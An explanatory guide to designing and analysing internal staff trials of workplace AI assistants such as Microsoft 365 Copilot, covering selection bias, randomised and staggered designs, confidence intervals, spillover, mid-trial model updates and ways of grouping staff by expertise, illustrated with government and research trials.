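# How to evaluate workplace AI assistants with large internal user trials

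## What an internal trial of an AI assistant is

An internal user trial is a time-limited release of an AI assistant to an organisation's own staff so that the organisation can evaluate it. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text in reply to a request. Staff use it for drafting, summarising, searching, coding and similar work. Some trials involve a few hundred people for a couple of weeks, and others involve tens of thousands for months. At the end, the organisation has to decide whether to buy the assistant, extend the trial or withdraw the assistant, and how sound that decision is depends heavily on choices the organisers made before the trial began.

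### What the assistant does

Most published trials have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which went on general sale to companies in November 2023. People in more than a million companies now use it, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft's own researchers. Copilot works inside the programs that office staff already use. In Outlook it summarises long email threads and drafts replies. In Teams, Microsoft's program for video meetings, it can list the action points from a meeting's transcript. In Word it drafts text and answers questions about a document. Copilot also has a separate chat window.

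When someone asks Copilot what the finance team agreed about travel costs, the software searches the emails, chats, documents and meeting records that person can open, which Microsoft links through a service called Microsoft Graph. It passes the most relevant passages to the language model along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot takes on the permissions of whoever is asking, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), so it retrieves nothing that the person could not have opened by hand. It can, however, reveal a file that the person should never have had access to, such as a salary list in a badly protected folder. Two organisations may therefore get quite different answers from the same version of Copilot because one keeps its files in better order.

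Counts and colleagues classified 175,274 chat requests from one week in February 2026. Almost 60% were for information or for improvements to existing text. The researchers estimate that 82% to 89% of Copilot chat is for work, compared with 27% for the public chatbot ChatGPT.

Some organisations build their own assistant. The UK's Department for Business and Trade trialled one, Redbox, from December 2024 to March 2025. The department's evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out in September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended. That delay was long, but half a year or more is normal, and most published results concern tools from 2023 to early 2025, which were much weaker than those on sale in December 2026.

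### Who runs trials, and for what decision

Government departments publish the fullest accounts of these trials. Companies run trials too, but many work under commercial confidentiality, according to interviews with 16 people who had experience of experiments on AI and human performance (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*). Software makers also organise trials among their customers.

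The most expensive decision is whether to buy the assistant. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, reported that the health service was extending Copilot to half a million people after a 30,000-person trial with a reported saving of 43 minutes a day. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, says in its *AI Data Drop* that nine of the 12 departments in the UK's cross-government trial of late 2024 kept their licences afterwards.

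An organisation that has decided to buy some licences must still decide who gets them. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) aimed partly to inform that decision, and found that neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than other users. It also found that staff checked Copilot's output inconsistently, which matters more for the rules on use than for the purchase. When HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, bought 32,000 licences, for example, it required staff to complete a 90-minute training session before getting access (Computer Weekly, *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*). The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) wanted evidence for decisions on investment, training and policy together.

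Sometimes a company seems to decide on a rollout before it has the trial results. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested an AI system among its customer service workers from 15 to 31 August 2024 and began giving it to all of them the next day, which left no time to analyse the results first. Such a trial can still measure the size of the effect, which is useful for planning, but it probably had little influence on the decision to roll out the system.

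### The statistical ideas

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people and work without the assistant. Suppose a policy officer needs three hours to write a briefing in September, gets a licence in October and needs two hours in December. By December she has also written a dozen more briefings on the subject, so without the assistant she would perhaps have needed two hours and twenty minutes. In that case the assistant saved her twenty minutes rather than the full hour. Nobody can observe how long she would have taken without it, so a trial needs a stand-in, usually a comparison group of colleagues without the licence. If those colleagues use a free chatbot instead, the trial measures what the paid licence adds to a free chatbot. That may be exactly what a buyer wants to know, but it is a narrower question than how AI affects office work.

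*Selection bias* is the error that arises when the people who take part, answer or get the tool differ from those who do not. For example, if a department gives licences to whoever asks, the people who ask tend to like new software, and many of them were already quick at clearing an inbox. When they are compared with everyone else, their existing speed will look like an effect of the assistant. The same thing happens with a questionnaire if enthusiasts fill it in and indifferent users ignore it. A larger trial does not remove the bias if people still choose whether to take part.

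*Random sampling* means choosing by lot whom to study, so that the participants resemble the whole workforce. *Random assignment* means deciding by lot which participants get the assistant, so that the licensed group and the comparison group should differ, on average, only in whether they have it. For that reason, the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends that evaluators consider random assignment before any other method. A firm that picks 500 employees by lot and gives them all licences will learn what its typical employee thinks of the assistant, but it will have no comparison group. A firm that asks for 500 volunteers and gives licences to 250 of them by lot can measure the effect on volunteers, but it can only guess whether reluctant staff would gain as much.

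The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers. To make the users more representative, it gave the rest to a random sample of staff, drawn to reflect the mix of directorates and grades. Random selection also creates a fair comparison group, the people in the same pool who were not selected. If the department had measured their work in the same way as that of the people selected, it would have had a small randomised trial at little extra cost.

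Even a well-drawn group gives only an estimate, because a different draw would give a slightly different figure. The Office for National Statistics' *What is uncertainty?* lists the usual measures of this uncertainty, two of which come up constantly in trials. The *standard error* is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For an average, it is the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals) divided by the square root of the number of people. The *95% confidence interval* is approximately the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the survey were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

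Suppose a firm randomly gives 100 staff a licence and keeps another 100 as the comparison group. The licensed group then averages 9 hours a week on email and the comparison group 10, with a standard deviation of 5 hours in each. The standard error of each average is 5/√100 = 0.5 hours, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 hours. The estimated saving is 1 hour, with a confidence interval of 1 ± 1.4, which runs from a loss of 0.4 hours to a saving of 2.4. The interval includes zero, so the assistant may have no effect. With 400 people in each group, the standard error would halve and the interval would narrow to between 0.3 and 1.7 hours.

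The interval accounts only for chance, not for other sources of error such as non-response, as the UK's Health and Safety Executive points out in *Sampling errors and confidence intervals*. A survey of several thousand keen users can therefore produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

### Three kinds of trial

In a feedback pilot, every participant has the assistant and the organisation asks them about it. For example, in the UK's cross-government trial, the Government Digital Service arranged Copilot licences for 20,000 government employees in late 2024 and surveyed them towards the end. *Evaluation findings*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, describes a government Copilot trial that also relied on surveys, interviews and focus groups. Over 2,000 participants from more than 50 agencies contributed to that evaluation. Feedback pilots are good at showing where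 people get stuck, which tasks they use the assistant for and what worries them. They have no comparison group, so any figure for time saved depends on users' own guesses at how long the work would have taken without the assistant.

A trial can compare users with unlicensed staff instead of relying on users to guess how they would have worked without the assistant. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did this in early 2025, when it surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without licences. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are similar, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the trial recorded.

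A randomised trial gives the assistant to people chosen at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports one in 66 firms, where half of 7,137 workers received Copilot for six months. Alibaba's experiment was another, with 647 workers and 680,676 customer chats. AI policy researchers often call such trials "human uplift studies", which measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance relative to a control group. Most are far smaller than the workplace trials. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. They concede that the name is unfortunate, because some of these studies find no uplift.

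### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

A benchmark tests a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, without involving users. Benchmarks are an inexpensive, repeatable way to compare models and rule out weak ones. The UK government calls such technical testing crucial to showing that a system is effective and safe, but treats measuring the system's impact as a separate exercise that draws on broader sources of evidence.

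Benchmarks mainly leave out the user, who has to think of using the assistant, give it the right material, and find and correct its mistakes. All of this takes time, and people often don't think of using the assistant. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of two AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes, among 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, while the other made no detectable difference.

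Lobentanzer's most striking case comes from METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. It had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks on software they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. A group of 54 machine-learning experts, who presumably knew the benchmark scores, had forecast a 38% speed-up. In another experiment, programmers building the same small, self-contained web server finished 56% faster with an assistant. That task looks much more like a benchmark question than like work on the long-lived software in METR's trial. METR tested tools from early 2025, so its result is no guide to how programmers fare with those of late 2026, but it does show how badly well-informed people can misjudge a tool's effect on work when they reason from what the tool can do.

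A public benchmark also contains no questions about an organisation's own files and procedures. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, found that such tests often do not fit a specialised assistant like the one they were building at the software company Adobe. Although an early version of their assistant had an error rate above 50%, its users did not seem to think it was that high. The researchers then sorted errors by severity and put answers that look right but are wrong in the worst class. A benchmark counts all of a model's wrong answers, but an employer has more to fear from *escaped errors*, the mistakes that remain in finished work after the user has checked it, which a test of the model alone cannot count.

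### Six claims a trial may have to support

People who say that a trial "worked" may mean any of the following.

1. People use it. Staff with a licence turn to the assistant regularly, and still do so once the novelty has gone.
2. People like it. They are satisfied, would recommend it and would be sorry to lose it.
3. People work faster. The same task takes less time, including the time spent checking and correcting what the assistant wrote.
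4. People work better. The finished work is better in the eyes of a competent judge, ideally one who does not know whether the assistant had a part in it.
5. People make no more serious errors. This needs its own evidence, because average quality can rise while rare, bad mistakes become more common. A team's letters may all become clearer while one letter a month cites a rule that does not exist.
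6. The organisation produces more. It closes more cases or shortens its queues, or it does the same work at lower cost.

A trial can show that staff like an assistant without showing that they work faster or that the organisation produces more. In the Department for Business and Trade pilot, 72% of the staff who returned a diary of their Copilot use were satisfied or very satisfied. They recorded small time savings on most kinds of task, but scheduling meetings and generating images took them longer with Copilot. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had led to higher productivity, and the colleagues without licences they interviewed had not noticed any improvement either. The department said it would need further evaluation to judge value for money.

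## Matching the trial design to the claim

Two of the six claims, that people use the assistant and that they like it, concern only the people who have it. An organisation can test them by handing out licences and tracking use and satisfaction. The other four compare work with and without the assistant, so testing them requires evidence of what would have happened without it.

It helps to write out the full claim before choosing a design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a template for the claim, which has to name the people and their task, the access they received, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. "Copilot saves time" might become "Among policy staff, a Copilot licence cut the time spent on email by 0.3 to 1.7 hours a week over three months, compared with a free chatbot."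 The design is not settled until organisers have decided what to compare the assistant with.

| Claim | Simplest design that can support it | What a weaker design leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People use it | One group with usage logs, running until the novelty has gone | Whether early curiosity lasts |
| People like it | One group, chosen by lot from the workforce | Whether only enthusiasts took part |
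| People work faster | Lot by person or by task | Whether the season, the workload or the people made the difference |
| People work better | Lot by person or by task, with markers who do not know who had the assistant | Whether the markers' opinion of AI coloured their marks |
| People make no more serious errors | The same, with many more pieces of work | Whether rare errors escaped notice |
| The organisation produces more | Lot by team, or a staggered start across teams, with output records | Whether individuals' savings ever reach the team's output |

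Claims about serious errors need the most evidence because these errors are rare. If one letter in 500 contains a serious error, a sample of 200 letters will probably contain none, whether or not the writers had an assistant.

### One group, measured once or twice

A feedback pilot, in which every participant has the assistant, is quick and cheap. Problems usually arise afterwards, when someone multiplies users' guesses at the time they saved by the number of employees and reports the result as a measured gain.

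A before-and-after trial adds a measurement from before the licences go out. The organisation then attributes any change to the assistant, which is right only if nothing else changed. The UK government's guidance gives an invented example of a department that puts an AI chatbot on its website two months after overhauling the site. Visitors become more satisfied and the call centre gets fewer calls, but the evaluators need surveys, interviews and monitoring data to judge how much of this the chatbot caused. In an office, the end of the financial year or a reorganisation can make it similarly hard to isolate the assistant's effect.

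An interrupted time series uses a longer series of measurements. The analyst takes, for example, weekly figures for the year before the assistant arrived, projects their trend forward and checks whether the later figures show a jump or a change of slope. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the UK government's manual on evaluation, notes that this works without a comparison group and can use existing administrative records. It therefore suits an assistant that everyone received on the same day, before anybody had planned an evaluation. The analyst has to allow for seasonal patterns, and another big change in the same month will still make the result unreliable.

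### A comparison group without a lot

When licences have already gone to volunteers, an evaluator can compare them with similar staff who don't have licences. One common method, propensity score matching, uses characteristics such as grade, job and age to estimate how likely each person was to get a licence, then compares licensed and unlicensed staff with similar probabilities. HM Treasury warns that these characteristics must be measured before the trial unless they are fixed, like year of birth, because the assistant may change anything measured afterwards.

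If the organisation measured both groups before and after, it can compare the changes instead of the levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose licensed staff go from 10 hours of email a week to 8, while unlicensed staff go from 9 to 8.5. The licensed group saved 2 hours and the unlicensed group saved half an hour, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 1.5 hours. The groups can start from different points, but the method assumes that without the assistant they would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful if, for example, many of the people who volunteered for a licence have just started a new job and would be getting faster anyway.

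An organisation that wants to allocate licences by need can create a better comparison by setting a cut-off. If everyone who handles more than 200 emails a week gets a licence, people who handle 205 should be much like people who handle 195. Comparing these two groups gives a result that holds for staff near the cut-off, but perhaps not for someone who handles 600.

### The Department for Work and Pensions trial

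The DWP trial, published in January 2026, shows how much can depend on statistical adjustment. From October 2024 to March 2025, the department gave 3,549 central-office staff a paid Copilot licence. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, on a first-come, first-served basis and often at a manager's discretion. The department did not measure how these people worked beforehand. In February 2025 it surveyed all the licence holders, and 48% replied. In March it surveyed a random sample of 9,300 unlicensed staff with a similar mix of business areas and grades, and 27% replied.

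The main outcome was the time people reported for eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. People answered in bands, and the analysts used the lower end of each band, so "15 to 30 minutes" counted as 15. They then estimated the gap between the groups with nine versions of a regression, which compares groups while holding other recorded differences constant.

| What the model held constant | Estimated saving, minutes a day | 95% confidence interval |
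|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7 to 12 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age and job category | 12 | 9 to 14 |
| The same, plus health condition | 11 | 9 to 14 |
| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 | 17 to 22 |
| The same, plus experience with AI tools | 19 | 17 to 22 |

The estimate stayed between 10 and 12 minutes until the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, when it jumped to 19. The intervals before and after the jump do not overlap, even though they are based on the same people's answers. The intervals do not account for the choice of model, and adding this one variable moved the estimate by about eight minutes, roughly three times each interval's margin of error. The 19-minute estimate therefore depends mainly on the decision to adjust for interest in AI.

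The department's analysts defend that decision by suggesting that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks anyway, for example because they like to refine their emails or try out new software. If so, a plain comparison would hide part of the saving, because licence holders were much keener than the comparison group. The analysts had also chosen the fullest model as their main one before they collected any data, so they did not pick it because it gave the largest figure.

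Their explanation is plausible, but the trial could not test it. The survey asked licence holders about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot, in some cases for months, and the evaluation acknowledges that this experience may have influenced their answers. If people who found Copilot useful now remember having been keen all along, the "interest" variable partly measures the effect of Copilot, and holding it constant distorts the estimate. The groups also differed so much in interest that the model probably had few keen people without licences to compare with keen people who had them. The evaluation also lists as a limitation that enthusiasts may have made Copilot look better than it is, which is the opposite of what the adjustment implies. Enthusiasm can evidently raise some estimates and lower others, since the same adjustment reduced the estimated gain in job satisfaction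 from 0.67 to 0.58 points on a seven-point scale.

Another problem is that the 19 minutes is an average of the estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes (meeting summaries) to 26 (searching for information). By these estimates, someone who did all eight would save 155 minutes a day, yet only 30% of users put their own saving at more than an hour. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported that staff had saved 19 minutes a day and did not mention the lower estimates. A safer conclusion is that licence holders reported spending less time on routine tasks than their colleagues did, but this design cannot establish how much less.

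A short survey before the licences went out would have recorded people's interest in AI without any influence from Copilot. If there were more applicants than licences, the department could also have chosen recipients at random.

### Licences by lot

Random assignment puts similar numbers of enthusiasts in both groups, so the analysis does not have to model enthusiasm. The organisers list everyone eligible, take baseline measurements and only then assign people at random, preferably within each expertise group (stratified randomisation). They record who ran the randomisation, when and with what software, to guard against later suspicion that a manager moved a favourite colleague between groups. Both groups then carry on with their normal work for the agreed period.

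The most common problem is that people do not stay in their assigned groups. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that some comparison workers in Microsoft's 66-firm experiment obtained Copilot licences anyway. Comparison workers may also use a different assistant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns that people in a comparison group may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that ordinary search engines increasingly have AI built in. If the assistant works, this contamination makes the measured difference between the groups too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking what people use but still analysing everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. Regrouping people by what they used would bring back the selection bias that random assignment removed.

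The comparison group's tools change from year to year. DWP gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, just after its surveys, so a repeat of the trial would compare the paid version with the free one. Where everybody already has the assistant, the organisation can instead randomly choose which staff get encouragement to use it, such as training or regular tips. Comparing the two groups then shows the effect of the encouragement. If the encouragement makes people use the assistant much more, the comparison also gives an indirect estimate of the effect of that extra use.

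Even with perfect random assignment, staff will know whether they have the assistant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial of how much chatbots help beginners with biology questions, notes that no placebo exists for a chatbot, so participants' expectations may affect the result. In an office, people who want to keep their licence also have a reason to report that the assistant helps. Records of the work itself are less prone to these biases than staff opinions are.

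A single randomised trial can support one claim but not another. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment among customer service workers at Alibaba. Workers with an AI assistant served customers faster and received higher ratings, but the rate of customer retrials, the study's objective measure of quality, hardly changed. The workers chose when to use the assistant, so the researchers could measure the effect of having access to it but not how much use would be best.

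### A waiting list with a staggered start

Managers often object to random assignment because half the staff go without the assistant. A waiting list addresses this objection because everyone eventually gets the assistant and random assignment decides only when. Medical researchers call the version with several starting dates a stepped wedge trial. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (2015) describes how groups switch to the new treatment in random order until all of them have it. The design also suits an IT department that can train only a few teams a month.

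For example, a firm might randomly assign its teams to three waves that start using the assistant in October, November and December, and measure every team each month from September. In November the first two waves have the assistant and the third does not, so the firm can compare teams with and without it in the same month.

The typical mistake is to compare all the months with a licence to all the months without, ignoring when those months fell. Suppose the assistant has no effect, but work is getting quieter, so the average monthly report takes 10 hours in September, 9 in October, 8 in November and 7 in December. The months without a licence fall mostly in early autumn and average 9.3 hours, while those with a licence fall mostly later and average 7.7. The firm would conclude that the assistant saves more than an hour and a half per report, when the whole difference comes from the quieter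 workload. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes write in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* that a significant number of published stepped wedge trials have this fault or others as serious.

The comparison group also shrinks with every wave. In the example, everyone has a licence from December, so the trial cannot show whether a saving lasts into the spring. People on the waiting list may put off suitable tasks until their licence arrives, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

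### Spillover and the lot by team

Spillover occurs when the licensed group's use of the assistant changes the comparison group's work. Randomised trials rely on this not happening, but it easily can among office colleagues. One DWP user said Copilot had also saved colleagues time, because the user no longer needed to ask them for help. Others gave demonstrations that prompted teammates to apply for licences.

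Spillover can bias the result in either direction. Suppose the assistant saves each licence holder 30 minutes a day, and each unlicensed teammate saves 10 because the licence holders share meeting summaries. A comparison within the team shows a saving of only 20 minutes. If licence holders still save 30 minutes but instead send longer, AI-drafted emails that take each teammate 10 extra minutes to read, the comparison shows a saving of 40 minutes, 10 of which are time the teammates lost.

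Randomly assigning whole teams keeps most of these effects inside one group. It is the better choice when people share meetings and documents, when they are likely to share the assistant's output, or when the claim is about something the team produces together, such as the number of cases it closes. It is less useful for people who work through separate queues and rarely exchange material. The organisers should define teams by who works with whom. Calendars and email records are a more reliable guide to this than the organisation chart.

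An organisation that licenses only a few people in each of many teams will learn little about how the assistant affects teams. In Microsoft's experiment, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had licences, even for workers with an above-average share of licensed colleagues. Dillon and colleagues say this may have kept them from detecting team-level effects.

When a trial randomizes by team, each participant adds less information, because people in one team share a manager, a workload and habits. Billot et al. (2024) point out that such trials have less statistical power than trials that randomize the same number of people individually, and that the analysis has to account for the similarity within groups. A trial with 200 people in 20 teams is in some respects closer to a trial of 20 people than of 200. With only four teams, one manager's resignation could determine the result.

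### A lot for each task

A trial can also randomize tasks instead of people, so that each person does some tasks with the assistant and some without. Each person then serves as their own comparison, which removes the differences between people and makes small trials possible. The UK government's guidance gives a hypothetical example of 12 grant officers who take four weeks to assess a batch of applications. Twelve people are too few to randomize usefully by person. Randomizing by officer-day, however, would divide 240 officer-days between working with the AI system and working without it, and randomizing by application would divide thousands of decisions. The guidance warns that switching between the two ways of working may confuse the officers and produce results that differ from those of normal use.

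Participants have to describe each task before they learn which condition it is assigned to, because otherwise they may choose easy tasks for one condition and hard ones for the other. METR followed this procedure in the early-2025 experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI, and in a larger experiment begun in August 2025. The later one involved 57 developers, 10 of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks.

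METR (2026) reported in February that it no longer trusted the design to measure the effect of current tools. The table shows its estimates. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

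Both intervals from the second experiment include zero, but METR was more worried about which developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment was therefore losing the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

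The time measurements also had problems. Some developers ran AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and worked on something else while they waited. A developer who had two tasks running during the same two hours and recorded two hours for each would log four hours. Some developers left tasks unfinished when random assignment ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, so the times were not always for comparable work.

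A reanalysis modestly supports METR's suspicion that the withheld tasks lowered its estimated speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were like the second group, including them would have raised the average. But the gap between 6% and 12% is small compared with the width of METR's confidence intervals.

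METR lists six alternatives to its old design. The closest is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. Another is to give every participant the same fixed tasks, which prevents them from withholding tasks but is less realistic than studying their own work. METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the withholding of tasks, but it would increase refusals and have less power to detect an effect.

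The other three alternatives give up all of this. METR could combine carefully worded questionnaires with studies of how people spend their time. It could test how well AI agents complete tasks by themselves, although that leaves out the user. It could also use observational data, such as public code records or transcripts of people's sessions with coding agents, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests analysing automatically.

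Results from observational data, like those from the DWP trial, depend on the model used to analyze them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as before, applied standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

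An employer can expect the same resistance wherever staff already depend on an assistant. It may do better to randomly assign staff to the current assistant or the proposed one, so that nobody has to work without AI. This trial shows whether to switch, but not how much either assistant saves compared with having no assistant.

### When the model changes in mid-trial

The supplier of an assistant can replace the language model behind it during a trial. The licensed group then tests two products, and the final estimate is an average over both, even though the organisation may no longer be able to buy one of them. This happened in the biology trial, when the AI company Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4, halfway through data collection. The researchers made it available to participants to mimic real conditions. Only 11% used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the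 results, but this is weak reassurance because so few people were involved.

How much an update distorts the results depends on the trial design. If licences are assigned by lot, both groups are observed over the same weeks, so the comparison remains fair even though it covers a mix of the old and new versions. A before-and-after trial cannot separate the effect of the update from that of anything else that happened at the time. In a staggered start, late waves begin with the better model, while early waves receive it after months of practice, so it is hard to tell the effect of practice from that of the update. Adjusting for calendar month does not solve this, because the update reaches only people with licences. The comparison group's free tools may also improve, which shrinks the measured difference even if the licensed assistant is as good as before.

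An organisation that runs its own assistant can often pin the model, which means keeping the same version throughout the trial. A customer of a hosted product such as Copilot usually depends on the supplier's timetable for updates, but it can ask for notice of changes and keep constant what it controls, including which features are switched on, which folders the assistant can search and what training staff are offered. If it has to change one of these, it should do so for all licence holders on the same day.

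The trial's log should record:

- the model's name and version, where the supplier discloses them
- the date of every update or new feature
- the assistant's settings, standing instructions and data sources
- the training and guidance that staff received, with dates
- the AI tools that the comparison group could use

With those dates, the analysts can report results from before and after an update separately. If a new model arrives in week 6 of a 12-week trial, the results from weeks 7 to 12 are closer to what the organisation would get if it bought the product, though their confidence interval is wider because they are based on less data. The difference between the two periods does not measure the improvement in the model alone, because users have also had more practice by then.

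## Grouping users by expertise

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. If an assistant saves trainees an hour a day but slows specialists down by half an hour, the average saving in a trial with equal numbers of both will be 15 minutes, even though neither group saved that amount. To detect such differences, organisers sort participants into expertise groups before the trial starts and then randomly assign licences within each group. They first have to decide what they mean by expertise, because it can mean at least four things, and one person can have a lot of one and little of another.

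### Four meanings of expertise

*Subject knowledge* is what someone knows about the work itself, such as tax law or an employer's procurement rules. According to *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), an economics paper, expertise combines judgement that people gain through practice with knowledge that they can write down and teach. A short test mainly measures the latter. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) used one in an experiment at Texas A&M University, where 179 students spent three days studying how large language models work, some with ChatGPT and some with ordinary materials. Before studying, the students had 30 minutes to answer 15 multiple-choice questions. A few were easy for anyone who had ever used a chatbot, so that almost nobody would score zero. Anand and Idan classed students with eight or more correct answers as advanced.

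A 30-minute test for 1,000 employees takes 500 hours of working time, plus the time of the specialists who write it. It also tends to favour a recent graduate over a colleague who has handled hundreds of awkward cases. An organisation that cares more about judgement can ask each person to work through a short real case and have a specialist mark the answer, though this takes more staff time. The quickest option is to ask people how much they know. Among Anand and Idan's students, self-ratings of machine-learning knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with test scores (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). However, students get marks all the time, and an employee who has not sat an exam for 20 years may judge their own knowledge less accurately.

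*Skill with AI tools* is the ability to write clear requests, check the answers and improve them over several rounds. People seem to be very bad at rating their own skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that gave people a questionnaire about their own AI knowledge and an objective test. The correlation between the two was 0.055 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16). All three studies came from one research programme, so the evidence is thin, but *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found similar results among 288 teachers in Taiwan. Correlations between parts of its questionnaire and parts of its test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, and some teachers overestimated themselves while others underestimated themselves. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced a test for adults, says that a self-rating reflects what people think they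 know.

That test now has a 12-question version with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. If it takes ten minutes, testing 1,000 employees will take about 170 hours of their time in total. However, it measures knowledge about AI, and Verí warns that someone may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it poorly. Verí also found no validated test that covers the whole job of supervising an AI agent, which includes limiting what it can access and checking that it did what it reported. A more direct measure is to give everyone the same small task with a free chatbot and have two assessors read the transcripts. The assessors can see whether people supplied the necessary background and questioned doubtful answers. Organisers should not mistake enthusiasm for skill, since the correlation between preferring to study with AI and being good at using it was only 0.26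 in Anand and Idan's experiment.

*Tenure and grade* are easy to collect, because the personnel system already holds them for everyone, and users can't exaggerate them. But tenure counts time with one employer, so a payroll specialist with 20 years' experience who changed jobs in May looks like a beginner. Grade often reflects responsibility for other people, and a director may not have drafted a routine letter in ten years. The same tenure also means different things in different workplaces. Someone with 18 months' service is experienced in a call centre, where by some estimates 60% of staff leave every year, but may still be learning the job in a tax authority.

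*Past performance* is the closest of the four to what an employer wants to know, if records of it exist. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) measured it from the records of customer-support agents at a firm that sells business software. Each month they ranked the agents at each employer on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. They averaged the three ranks, then averaged the results over three months to reduce the effect of a single lucky month. Customers went to whichever agent was free, so no agent systematically got the harder ones.

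Records are less reliable when work is not shared out so evenly. At Alibaba, the software that matches customers to agents takes past performance into account, so good and bad agents may not get the same kinds of customers. Records can also be sparse. *Generative AI in Action* sorted Alibaba's agents into fifths by their average customer rating over four weeks, but customers rated only about 15% of chats, or roughly 37 per agent. Individual ratings vary so much that an average of 37 ratings typically misses an agent's true level by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The average scores of neighbouring fifths were only 0.4 to 0.7 points apart, so chance probably put many agents in the wrong fifth.

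Managers can rate each person's expertise where nobody counts the output, as in most policy work. At two minutes per person, this takes about 33 hours for 1,000 staff. Some managers rate generously and others strictly, and most notice confident staff more easily than careful ones. Asking managers to rank their own staff on one named task, such as drafting replies to complaints, removes the difference between generous and strict managers, but it makes the best person in a weak team look equal to the best in a strong one.

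### Why one scale is not enough

Many trials ask participants to rate themselves on a single scale from novice to expert. The table shows how that scale changes when subject knowledge and AI skill are treated separately.

| | Little AI skill | Much AI skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Little subject knowledge** | A trainee who types one vague request, gets a vague answer and gives up | A trainee who turns out polished letters in minutes and may not notice that one cites a repealed rule |
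| **Much subject knowledge** | An experienced caseworker who would spot the repealed rule at once but hardly ever opens the assistant | A specialist who gives the assistant exact instructions and throws away bad answers |

Suppose a firm scores job expertise and skill with AI assistants out of 10 and adds the two scores. A trainee who is fluent with AI gets 2 + 8 and a sceptical but experienced caseworker gets 8 + 2, so both land in the "intermediate" group with 10 points. Yet the trainee needs someone to check their letters, while the caseworker needs an hour's training on the assistant. If the assistant speeds up the trainee's work but not the caseworker's, the group's average will show a modest gain that describes neither of them.

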